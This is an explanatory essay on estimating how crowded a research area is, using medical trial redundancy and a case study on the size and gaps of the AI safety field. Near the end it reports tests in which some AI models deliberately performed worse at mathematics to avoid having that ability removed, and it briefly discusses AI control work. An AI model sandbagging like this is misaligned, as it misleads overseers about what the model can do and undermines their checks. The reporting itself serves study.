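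In the simplest version, trial i gives an estimate y<sub>i</sub> of the drug's effect, with a standard error s<sub>i</sub> that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The combined estimate and its standard error are

$$\bar y=\frac{\sum y_i/s_i^2}{\sum 1/s_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/s_i^2}}.$$

A trial with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. If all trials are the same size, the second trial reduces the combined standard error by 29% and the thirteenth by only 4%.

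In *Accumulating Research* (2014), Clarke, Brice and Chalmers gathered reports of more than 1,500 such analyses. One is about streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced the odds of dying by about 26%, with a plausible range of 8% to 41%. Researchers then ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients. These narrowed the range but hardly changed the estimate.

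Fergusson and colleagues published another analysis in 2005, of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. The first trial, in 1987, had only 22 patients and suggested an enormous benefit. By the twelfth, in June 1992, about 2,500 patients had taken part and the estimate had settled. If half of untreated patients needed a blood transfusion, about 20% of treated patients would. Researchers published 52 more trials over the next ten years, which raised the estimate for treated patients to about 25% but never put the drug's ability to reduce transfusions in serious doubt.

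Many of the later researchers seem not to have known what earlier ones had found. Kim and Hasford (2020), in *Redundant trials can be prevented*, report that the aprotinin papers cited a fifth of the relevant earlier trials on average, and that 7 of 44 later papers cited the largest one. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, also found low citation rates in 1,523 trials from across medicine. The typical report cited 21% of the earlier trials of the same treatment. Where there were at least five earlier trials, 46% of reports cited one or none. The typical report cited two earlier trials, regardless of how many existed.

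Some of these researchers may have read earlier trials without citing them. Citing earlier work has also become more common. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* reports that the share of trial reports citing a systematic review (a thorough search for all the evidence on a question) rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onward.

People can tell more easily in hindsight when a question was settled. Early trials tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefits, and someone who recalculates after every trial has more chances to be fooled by luck. Clarke and colleagues mention a study of 65 meta-analyses in which the estimate typically came within 10% of its final value after four trials. But the researchers couldn't tell in advance which estimates would keep changing. A newcomer who finds several clear early results should check how good the trials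 were before deciding the question is closed.

### An example in eight steps

Most projects are only partly covered, and a newcomer has to judge how much the people already working on one will leave for her to do. Suppose the biologist wants to develop a blood test that predicts which people infected with tuberculosis will become ill. A health ministry will choose its screening programme in five years, and the test will be useful only if it is ready by then. She finds that 300 people have recently published on tuberculosis testing.

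Suppose also that each approach to the test has a 50% chance of being workable, and that each full-time researcher using a workable approach has a 2% chance a year of producing the test. The table shows how many percentage points the biologist would add to the chance of having a test in time, as she learns more about what other people are doing. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What she learns | Points she adds | If the problem is ten times harder |
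|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact result | 300 people publish on the topic | almost 0 | 0.02 |
| 2. Convert names into full-time effort | They amount to 60 full-time researchers | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 3. Count only effort on that result | 15 of the 60 want the same test | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| 4. Add work under other names | 5 more people want it | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 5. Sort the effort by approach | The 20 use three approaches | 2.0 | 0.45 |
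| 6. Look for failed attempts | One approach has already failed | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| 7. Forecast who will enter | More people are coming | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| 8. Ask what nobody will do | Nobody will try a fourth approach | 1.6 | 0.42 |

In the first four rows, she assumes that everyone uses the approach she would use. If n other people are working on the project, her joining raises the chance of success by 0.5 × e<sup>−0.1n</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>). From the fifth row on, she makes the same calculation for each approach, multiplies the result by the chance that all the other approaches fail, and picks the approach where she would add most.

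If she had stopped at the list of 300 names, she would have given up the project. In the right-hand column, each person's yearly chance is 0.2% instead of 2%. Her estimate there hardly changes after the third step, because crowding matters less when a problem is very hard. Someone confident that her problem is that hard can stop counting early and spend the time judging which approach is most likely to work.

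### The exact result

The biologist should describe the result precisely enough to recognise a paper that reports it. For example, instead of "better tuberculosis testing", which is a topic, the biologist could specify a blood test that a rural clinic can afford and that predicts who will become ill with tuberculosis within two years.

Aprotinin shows why the wording matters. The trials had settled whether it reduced transfusions, but not whether it affected how many patients died. In 2008, a large trial called BART found about 50% more deaths among patients who took aprotinin than among those who took rival drugs. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, re-examined 51 of the earlier randomised trials. Only seven were designed to study deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference. So in 1993 a large trial of deaths could have added a great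 deal, even though another small trial of transfusions would have added almost nothing.

Even "deaths" is too broad a description of the question, because the answer can depend on what the drug is compared with. David Henry, who led the review that Rosén criticised, replied that his team's updated analysis found more deaths with aprotinin than with the rival drugs, but not more than with a placebo or no treatment. European regulators later found problems with how BART was run, and in 2012 a committee recommended allowing the drug back on the market. People were still arguing about deaths twenty years after the transfusion question was settled.

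### How much effort there really is

A list of authors includes people who contributed a statistical analysis to one paper and students who have since left. There is no standard way to convert names into full-time effort. The biologist could look up 30 of the 300 authors and estimate how much of their time goes into tuberculosis testing. If the average is a fifth, the 300 authors are equivalent to about 60 full-time researchers.

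Projects differ in size as well. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers around the world rushed to test the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) pooled 26 hydroxychloroquine trials, with 10,012 patients in total, and found that the drug slightly increased the odds of dying. Two of the trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity, had about two thirds of the patients. The other 24 averaged 143 each. Counting trials would give each of these small ones as much weight as RECOVERY, which had 4,716 patients.

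The quality of the work matters too. The largest aprotinin study in Henry's review had 1,784 patients, but Rosén found that it wasn't a randomised trial, and its senior author later agreed that it fell short of modern standards. A journal has since retracted one of the hydroxychloroquine trials, but *Author Correction* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined result is the same without it.

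The biologist should also account for skill, weighting each person by their chance of success relative to hers. Suppose that of the 15 full-time researchers looking for the same test, three are twice as likely as she is to find it, six are about as likely, and six are students who are half as likely. Together they count as 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. If all 15 were students, they would count as seven or eight.

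### Problems and solutions

The biologist's estimate rises most at the third step, when she stops counting people who work on the same topic but want a different result. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should measure the effort going into a particular solution, not into the problem as a whole. Its main example is nuclear war. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that on working out how to feed people afterwards if smoke blocks out the sun.

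The distinction is a matter of degree, because every solution brings problems of its own. Mass vaccination is a solution to disease, but somebody then has to work out how to deliver the vaccines and persuade people to take them. One commenter suggested thinking of a cause as a cluster of solutions that need similar knowledge and contacts.

You can also count too narrowly. Another commenter worked with aptamers, molecules that can detect other molecules. A company that makes aptamer sensors has hardly any competitors if it counts only other aptamer companies, but a huge number if it counts everyone who sells a test for the same thing. The essay describes protecting rainforests as a neglected answer to climate change, and a third commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy gets more money.

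A good rule is to count everyone whose success would make the newcomer's work unnecessary, whatever method they use. The biologist can leave out people developing a faster test for patients who are already ill, but she has to include anyone who might predict illness from a chest scan that rural clinics could afford. She also needs to count the people who share her approach, but only to judge how much of it they have already explored.

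A count of the people working on one particular solution goes out of date over the course of a long-term plan. Someone choosing what to study for the next twenty years would do better to compare whole fields, because the most promising solutions will have changed by the time she is ready to work on them.

### Work under other names

Other people may want the same result but describe it in different words. In the example, five veterinary scientists are trying to predict which infected cattle will become ill, using methods that would also work in people. The biologist would miss them if she searched only for human tuberculosis. She can find such work by asking who else would benefit from the answer and checking who cites the papers her project depends on.

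Existing work may also be in another language. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* (Jia, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found 983 trials in mainland China that compared a standard heart attack treatment with a placebo or no treatment. Of these, 775 were still recruiting patients more than a year after Chinese guidelines firmly recommended the treatment. All but two of the 775 appeared in Chinese-language journals, and none was in a trial register. A newcomer who searched only the registers and English-language journals would have missed nearly all of them.

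Jia and colleagues estimate that the standard treatments would have prevented 3,305 heart attacks and other cardiac events, including 1,091 deaths, among the 18,819 patients in those trials' control groups.

### Whether the teams are trying different things

Suppose that of the 20 people who now count as rivals, 13 measure gene activity in the blood, five measure proteins and two measure immune cells. The biologist would add 2.0 percentage points by joining the two who measure immune cells, but only 0.9 by joining the 13 who measure gene activity. She would add more with the less crowded approach partly because fewer people are using it, and partly because it might work when the others don't.

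This assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. She can test the assumption by asking what single problem would make two of them fail. If all three teams were using the same collection of stored blood, and the samples had deteriorated, they would all fail, so three approaches would give little more protection than one.

Many teams tested the same treatments during the pandemic. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials by 9 April 2020, of which 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. Eleven of the 689 aimed for more than 5,000 participants, and 169 smaller trials were testing the same treatments as those eleven.

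### Unpublished work and failed attempts

Other people's projects are easier to find in medicine than in most fields, because researchers are supposed to describe each trial in a public register before they recruit the first patient. A newcomer can see there what others are planning, how many patients they want and when they expect to finish, often years before they publish anything.

Registers leave out some trials and are misleading about others. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from the files of ethics committees, which must approve a trial before it begins. They followed 347 trials that committees in four countries approved in 2016.

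| What happened to the trial | Share of the 347 |
|---|---|
| Researchers never registered it | 5.8% |
| They registered it only after recruiting patients | 9.5% |
| They stopped it early | 31.1% |
| They had made no results public after 8.5 years | 20.5% |

Companies left 8% of their trials without public results, compared with 34% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials that stopped early, usually because too few patients joined, were especially likely to go unreported. A newcomer planning to recruit the same kind of patient would want to know that an earlier trial had found too few.

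Researchers also neglect to update their entries. *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* (Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2024) covered 357 registered trials of three treatments, including 192 of hydroxychloroquine and the closely related drug chloroquine. Of the 77 that had led to a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, 39 were still listed as ongoing. Some researchers may also have registered the same trial twice. So a register can overstate how much work is under way as well as miss some of it.

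A count of existing projects also depends on which projects it includes. *Open science saves lives* gives 218 registered trials of hydroxychloroquine by 26 April 2020, about twice the figure of 110 for 9 April. Some of the increase may be new trials, but the lower figure leaves out trials that combined the drug with something else. In June, Axfors and colleagues found 146 trials because they included only randomised trials of treatment. A newcomer who copies a figure from another paper may therefore get a count that leaves out relevant trials or includes irrelevant ones.

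The best way to find unpublished work is to ask. Axfors and colleagues wrote to the teams behind 83 trials that seemed relevant, and 47 replied. This gave them results from 14 unpublished trials, half of all the trials in their analysis. Most other fields have no registers, so newcomers there depend even more on asking, and on lists of grants, doctoral theses and conference talks.

In the example, the biologist learns that a company had ten people work on immune cells for five years without success and published nothing. If the approach were workable, fifty person-years of work at 2% a year would have failed 37% of the time. The chance that it is workable therefore falls from 50% to 27%. She would now add only 1.1 points by working on immune cells, so she switches to proteins, where she would add 1.7. She should also ask why the company failed. If its staff spent most of the five years waiting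 for blood samples, she would have much less reason to switch.

### Who will arrive and who will leave

The ministry will choose in five years, so the biologist has to count everyone who will work on the test before then. Suppose a foundation has just announced grants for ten researchers to work on proteins, starting in two and a half years. They will work for half of the five years, so they count as five researchers. Her contribution to the protein approach then falls from 1.7 points to 1.1.

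New grants, advertised jobs and growing numbers of doctoral students can all be signs that a field is about to fill up. A field can also fill up when the work suddenly becomes cheaper or easier. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, was attractive to test against COVID-19 because doctors already knew how to use the pill safely and laboratory tests on cells had given encouraging results. American regulators authorised its emergency use in March 2020. Anyone who counted rivals in February and started work in April would have had a badly outdated count.

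People also leave projects before they are finished. RECOVERY and Solidarity had stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine by mid-June 2020, and other teams then found it hard to recruit. Researchers eventually suspended, withdrew or cut short 70 of the 192 trials in Fincham and colleagues' study. A newcomer should therefore give less weight to projects that may never finish. Going by Speich and colleagues' figures, she might expect nearly a third of ordinary medical trials to stop early.

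Some researchers keep starting trials after a question has a clear answer. In February 2021, a systematic review concluded that hydroxychloroquine had little or no effect on deaths from COVID-19 and that nobody should run further trials, but researchers registered eight more.

### What nobody intends to do

People already in a field usually know what they have decided to leave out. The biologist could ask each team what it would do with two more people, what it has chosen not to try and why, and whether her own plan would duplicate anything it has funding to do. Asking about funding is important because researchers often mention plans they have no money to carry out.

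Suppose the leaders of two teams tell her that a fourth approach, measuring small molecules in the blood, has about a 40% chance of being workable. Neither team will try it, because their grants commit them to other methods. The biologist would add 1.6 points by working on it, more than she would add with any other approach, even though it is slightly less likely to work than the gene or protein approaches. If the problem were ten times harder, she would do better to stay with proteins, because avoiding rivals would matter less than choosing the likelier approach.

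These conversations can also lead people to combine their work. *Hydroxychloroquine/chloroquine for the treatment of hospitalized patients with COVID-19* describes how, from April 2020, researchers contacted the leaders of registered trials, encouraged them to share their plans, and pooled data from similar trials. *Moving fast but going slow* proposes that the committees that monitor patients' safety in similar trials should talk to each other. These committees can see results long before anyone else, so they could notice sooner when several trials together had answered a question.

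### Replication and wasteful duplication

Repeating work isn't always a waste. Kim and Hasford call a trial redundant if existing evidence is enough to answer its question satisfactorily. Regulators typically ask for two large trials before approving a drug, so the second isn't redundant even if it copies the first exactly.

A useful test is whether the result could change what anybody believes or does. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing how much one would learn from a replication and from a different study at the same cost. If a surprising finding rests on one experiment, a direct replication, which repeats the experiment as closely as possible, may be the best choice. If the finding already seems solid, a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different way, may be more informative. Checking another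 of a theory's predictions is often a better way to test the theory.

In the original "Mozart effect" experiment, people did better on a test of spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. Later researchers found that the improvement was much smaller than it had seemed, and that it came from a lift in mood, which didn't require Mozart or even music. Repeating the experiment exactly could have shown that the effect was small, but finding its cause required changing the music.

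Many small studies of the same question are useful only if someone combines them. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 25% to 20%. A trial with 143 patients, the average size of the smaller hydroxychloroquine trials, would detect the benefit only about 11% of the time. The large RECOVERY trial, with as many patients as 33 such trials, would detect it about 97% of the time. If 33 teams each ran a small trial and reported it separately, three or four would announce that the drug worked and the rest would find no clear effect. If they agreed to use the same methods and pool their data, they could learn about as much as they would from one trial the size of RECOVERY.

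Separate trials can also make a useless drug look effective. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* counted 143 studies of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine in one American register. It warns that they were competing for patients and that some might find a benefit by chance. If the drug did nothing and each study had the usual 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, the chance of at least one doing so would be 97%.

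The biologist should therefore decide at the first step whether she wants just a test or one that somebody independent has checked. If four teams are racing to produce a test and none plans to check another's, producing the test is well covered, but nobody is working on the independent check.

### Gaps in busy fields and good reasons for empty ones

A busy field may still have a gap if everybody measures the same thing. Tranexamic acid reduces bleeding during surgery, and its effect on transfusions was clear after the third trial, in 1993. By 2011, researchers had run 129 trials, but it was still uncertain whether the drug caused dangerous blood clots or affected the risk of death.

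There may also be a gap, despite many studies, if every study is too small. Over 23 years, researchers ran 16 trials of steroids for people with serious head injuries. Even together, these didn't show whether steroids made patients more or less likely to survive. A very large trial later showed that they increased deaths.

In other cases, reviewers have described the gap in print, but most later studies have not filled it. In a 2000 systematic review of ways to prevent pain from injections of propofol, an anaesthetic, the reviewers questioned the need to look for yet another painkiller. They recommended comparing new treatments with the best existing one and including children. Kim and Hasford report that researchers ran 136 more trials afterwards, and that only 36% did either.

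An empty field is harder to judge, since there may be nobody in it to ask. The newcomer can ask people in neighbouring fields whether they have considered the project. She has good reason to stay away if:

- somebody tried it, can explain why it failed, and the explanation still holds;
- people already get the same answer more cheaply in another way, as with the aptamer sensors;
- nobody would do anything differently if they had the answer;
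- several well-informed people have considered it separately and give the same specific objection.

If they say only that the project isn't the kind of thing their field does, or that no journal would be interested, she has learned little about whether it is worthwhile. An objection may also be out of date, as with the human genes that biologists ignored because those genes were hard to study with the tools of the 1980s. The two team leaders in the example passed over small molecules because of their grants, which have nothing to do with whether the approach would work.

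## A worked case on how well covered AI safety research is

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who worry about the long-term future have recommended it for years, partly because so few others were doing it. That makes it a good field for trying out the steps for judging coverage. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working on it directly, and gave the lack of interest outside effective altruism as a key reason the work seemed so useful.

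That reason has weakened as the field has grown. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. If returns are logarithmic, a thirtyfold increase means one more person adds a thirtieth of what she would have added in 2017. But estimates of the field's size differ widely, mostly because people disagree about who should be counted.

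### Whom the counts include

80,000 Hours soon raised its figure, as Hilton explained in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) goes through the field one organisation at a time. For the Mint newspaper column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the data firm Glass.ai searched online profiles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for 80,000 Hours, gives the widest figure.

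| Estimate | Date | Whom it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | People working directly on AI safety, but not those still training for it | 300 |
| Hilton | January 2023 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 |
| *Growth Analysis* | September 2025 | People doing safety work at AI safety organisations | 1,100 |
| Qureshi | February 2026 | People working on the most important problems AI could cause | a few thousand |
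| Glass.ai | March 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 |

The 1,100 are full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one, and they aren't all researchers. About 600 do technical work. The other 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy, and include 50 people at the European AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. The analysis describes its count as an intuitive guess based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

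Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum found that it undercounts in some places and overcounts in others. An academic pointed out that it misses university researchers who do the same work without calling it AI safety, and the author agreed. Someone at a Cambridge research centre said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on the relevant risks. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years were higher than in the author's 2022 version, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. That inference is weak because the new version assumes that every organisation has had its current staff since it opened, which raises the figures for past years regardless of the true number now.

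Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on the definition used. *Growth Analysis* counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, including only teams that work full time on technical safety or on understanding how models work internally. Six months later, Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, but it also included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report bugs for a reward. Anthropic replied that even 119 was much too low, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

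The table therefore can't be read as a record of growth from 300 to several thousand people. *Growth Analysis* is a second count by an author who had found 400 people in 2022, and even some of that increase comes from adding organisations he had missed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that a search in late April 2026 found no reliable estimate for that year.

For someone choosing between fields, the disagreement may not matter much. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the number at a few thousand, and notes that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Whether AI safety has 1,000 people or 4,000, it is far smaller than the effort on climate change. For someone already in AI safety who is choosing a project, the total is nearly useless, for the same reason that the biologist couldn't use her list of 300 names.

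### What universities contribute without trying

Some researchers think that academics outside the field contribute about as much to AI safety as the dedicated organisations do. They start from an estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. Most of these academics want to make AI more capable, but some of their work also makes it safer. For example, a system that is less likely to fail when its input contains small errors is both more useful and less dangerous.

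To estimate the relevant share, let c be the share of academic AI research that goes into capabilities and s the share that goes into the safety of present systems. Let a be the share of capabilities research that also makes present systems safer, and b the share of work on present safety that will still help with far more powerful systems. The relevant share is then

$$(ca+s)\,b.$$

With invented values of 80% for c, 5% for s, 5% for a and 10% for b, this comes to 0.9%, or 810 out of 90,000 academics. But people who aren't trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it, so in the argument a year of their work counts as only a fifth of a year of dedicated work. Critics think the right discount could be very different. One critic wouldn't be surprised if work done without the danger in mind were 10% less useful, or 98% less.

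| Discount for work that isn't aimed at the problem | 10% | 80% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated researchers to whom the 810 are equivalent | 729 | 162 | 16 |

The academics might add almost nothing to the 600 technical people in *Growth Analysis*, or they might more than double the total. Another critic tried to avoid the discount by judging the results directly, and guessed that the dedicated groups had done about 70% of the useful work. If that were still true, everyone else's work would equal that of about 260 more people.

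A different reply is that nearly every field has neighbours like these. Biologists who study animals help people who care about animal welfare, but nobody concludes that animal welfare is well covered. If neighbours doubled the effective size of every field, the fields would keep the same order, and a newcomer should choose as before. Counting neighbours changes her choice only if AI safety gets more help for its size than the alternatives do. That is likely if the alternative is climate change, which has a huge workforce of its own, but less likely if it is another very small field.

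Future work may matter more than present work here. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve some safety problems, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that rips open sofa cushions to get at the dust. Both sides of the debate expect universities or companies to do much more safety research as AI improves. That research should cover fairly well the problems that stop companies from selling products. There is much less reason to expect it to cover a problem that will first appear in systems more powerful than any on the market, because customers have not yet encountered it.

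### Crowded and empty parts of the field

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts technical work into research agendas and estimates how many people work on some of them. The largest estimate is more than 500 full-time people "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", in which companies keep adjusting a model until its answers are acceptable. The estimate for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is 10 to 50.

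If the whole technical field has 600 people, 500 of them can't be working on one agenda. The counts differ because Arb Research includes the teams that prepare commercial models for release, while *Growth Analysis* leaves most of those people out. A company needs much of their work just to have a product, so a newcomer who did it would probably be filling a job the company would have filled anyway.

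*Growth Analysis* also assigns its organisations to categories. Adding up the entries for those still active gives these totals for six of them:

| Category | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
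| Control (getting useful work from a model that may be trying to do harm) | 11 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of systems that pursue goals) | 8 |

A newcomer who relied on the table's count of 11 people working on control would underestimate how many already do, because the analysis puts each organisation in only one category. Those 11 all belong to two small organisations that specialise in control. The analysis counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, although Arb Research lists a control team there. Arb Research also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute as working on control.

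Agent foundations is probably a small field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten people working on it, more than all the remaining groups together, until it closed that research in 2024. To judge whether the small number is an opportunity or a warning, a newcomer needs to know why people left. One explanation is that many safety researchers came to expect dangerous AI to come from the methods companies already use, so they moved to studying those methods. A newcomer who agrees with them should be worried by the departures, but one who thinks dangerous AI will need some new idea has a reason to value agent foundations more than they do.

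Arb Research says it spent about two hours on each entry in its review, used only public information and doesn't specialise in most of the agendas. Readers can use the review to tell an agenda with hundreds of people from one with a few dozen, but when the estimate is 10 to 50 people, the value of one more person is uncertain by a factor of about five. Someone choosing between two small agendas would do better to write to the researchers listed under each.

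She should also ask how the agendas depend on one another. If two of them are different ways of doing the same job, it may not matter that one has few people. But suppose that a safe system needs both, and that the first has an 80% chance of success and the second 10%. Raising the second's chance by one percentage point then raises the overall chance by 0.8 points, while the same improvement in the first raises it by only 0.1. So a field with plenty of people in total can still have too few working on the agenda that most limits its chance of success.

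### Whether researchers are what the field lacks

In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Organisations therefore hired only people who could work with little help, and turned away promising candidates even when they had the money to hire more people.

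Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 supervisors who can each look after four juniors, and 600 juniors who want to work. Only 400 of the juniors can work, so another junior would add nothing, while another supervisor would put four more juniors to work. A single headcount of 700 doesn't show this difference.

The shortage of supervisors may get worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as *Growth Analysis* counted in the whole field. Some may attend more than one programme, and many won't find jobs in the field. Even so, a student deciding in 2026 whether to train as a junior researcher should compare herself with the people who will be looking for work when she finishes, and there may be thousands of them.

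Other jobs have far fewer qualified candidates. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and good projects go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Organisations also struggle to find experienced managers, including research managers, who needn't be outstanding researchers themselves. Much less information has been published about policy jobs.

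These are mostly employers' opinions, and employers may want people who would help their own organisation more than the field. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and hasn't checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. But its main finding fits the large number of people coming out of the fellowships. Technical research in general is no longer obviously in short supply, but research by people who can choose a good question and pursue it alone still is.

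### How quickly AI can change the count

The people MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years, because AI would do more of the routine work. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who can start entirely new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. So a newcomer has to forecast what AI systems will do as well as what other people will do, which mathematicians have recently found hard.

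In late July 2026, a reporter talked to more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but nobody could have predicted so much effort in under four days from a list of the people working on the problem.

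On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by AI, which The Indian Express' *Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee* describes as 372 families of results. At the time, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at MIT, were finishing a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chance of staying in mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. About three quarters also felt less inclined to work on hard problems.

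These answers partly reflect concerns about jobs and morale, so they don't directly measure how many results the respondents expected AI to reach first. The survey also covers only a short period, as its team points out in VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*, and it closed just after the October release. Still, a student who chose a three-year problem in July because only two other people were working on it would have had good reason to reconsider by October.

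Coverage also became harder to check, because a newcomer can't learn about unpublished work from people who are afraid to discuss it. Some of the young mathematicians no longer wanted to share unfinished work, and doctoral students in India worried that AI would beat them to a result if they discussed it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes how OpenAI and a group around the New York mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked separately on the same problem and then publicly disputed the credit.

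Some of the discouraged mathematicians may move into AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that July, joined OpenAI's safety team and told Understanding AI that he was trying to direct as many people as he could into the field. A newcomer to AI safety may therefore face more competition, both from AI and from people who left other subjects because of it.

### Ten thousand agents with the same idea

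Many agents won't necessarily cover many approaches. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, warn that agents without a shared record of what others are trying can repeatedly run the same analyses. If 100 agents each choose at random among 100 equally promising approaches, they will try only about 63 of them. The same arithmetic left some ideas untouched in Gabrovski's model of firms. Copies of one model may try fewer approaches than agents choosing at random, because they are likely to favor the same ones.

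Oyama and colleagues propose a shared "blackboard" where agents post their methods, settings and results. When one agent reproduces another's result, both would earn a reward, which gives them a reason to describe their work properly. They haven't yet tested the design. A company can easily make its own agents share a record, but it has much less reason to share one with a rival, so agents from different companies could still duplicate each other's work.

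Someone choosing a project should therefore give AI effort less weight than the number of agents suggests, especially on an unusual approach. It should get nearly full weight on a famous problem with an obvious approach, because even badly coordinated agents will try the obvious approach.

### What to leave to later AI

If AI systems will soon do some piece of safety research well and cheaply, a person who does it now only makes the result available sooner. This applies Bostrom's argument for postponing questions to a field he considered urgent. Some researchers already work on getting AI to solve safety problems, including ones that people don't yet know how to solve.

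Suppose developers will need two results in five years, and a newcomer has a 5% chance of finding whichever one she works on by then. Nobody else is working on either, but AI systems have an independent 90% chance of finding the first in time and a 20% chance of finding the second. Her work would raise the chance of having the first result in time by half a percentage point, or the second by four points. The first would have to be worth eight times as much as the second before she should choose it. To compare the projects, she needs to judge which one AI is less likely to finish in time, but she doesn't need to know exactly when AI will overtake her.

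The main doubt about leaving safety research to AI is whether systems good enough to do it will arrive before systems dangerous enough to need it. If the same system is both capable and dangerous, people need to have done at least enough safety research beforehand to use it without disaster, which is the purpose of the work on control.

People also need a way to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good. 80,000 Hours describes tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which some models did worse at mathematics when they had reason to think that a high score would get that ability removed. If a model held back like this on safety research, a problem would be less well covered than it seemed. Other AI systems could help check the research, for instance by arguing opposite sides of a question before a human judge. But somebody first has to find out whether the judge usually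 reaches the right answer, without just relying on what the systems being checked say.

Some work takes a long time no matter how many agents are available. A government has to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, and a junior researcher needs years of practice before she can supervise others. Starting such work early can save years, even if AI later does all the legal drafting.

Routine experiments on an established method are at the other extreme. A researcher can leave many of them for later AI systems, unless someone needs the results now or a newcomer is running them mainly to learn. She could instead write down exactly what result the field wants, which approaches have failed, and why. Whoever takes up the problem next will need that record, because without it 10,000 agents may begin by repeating the failures.
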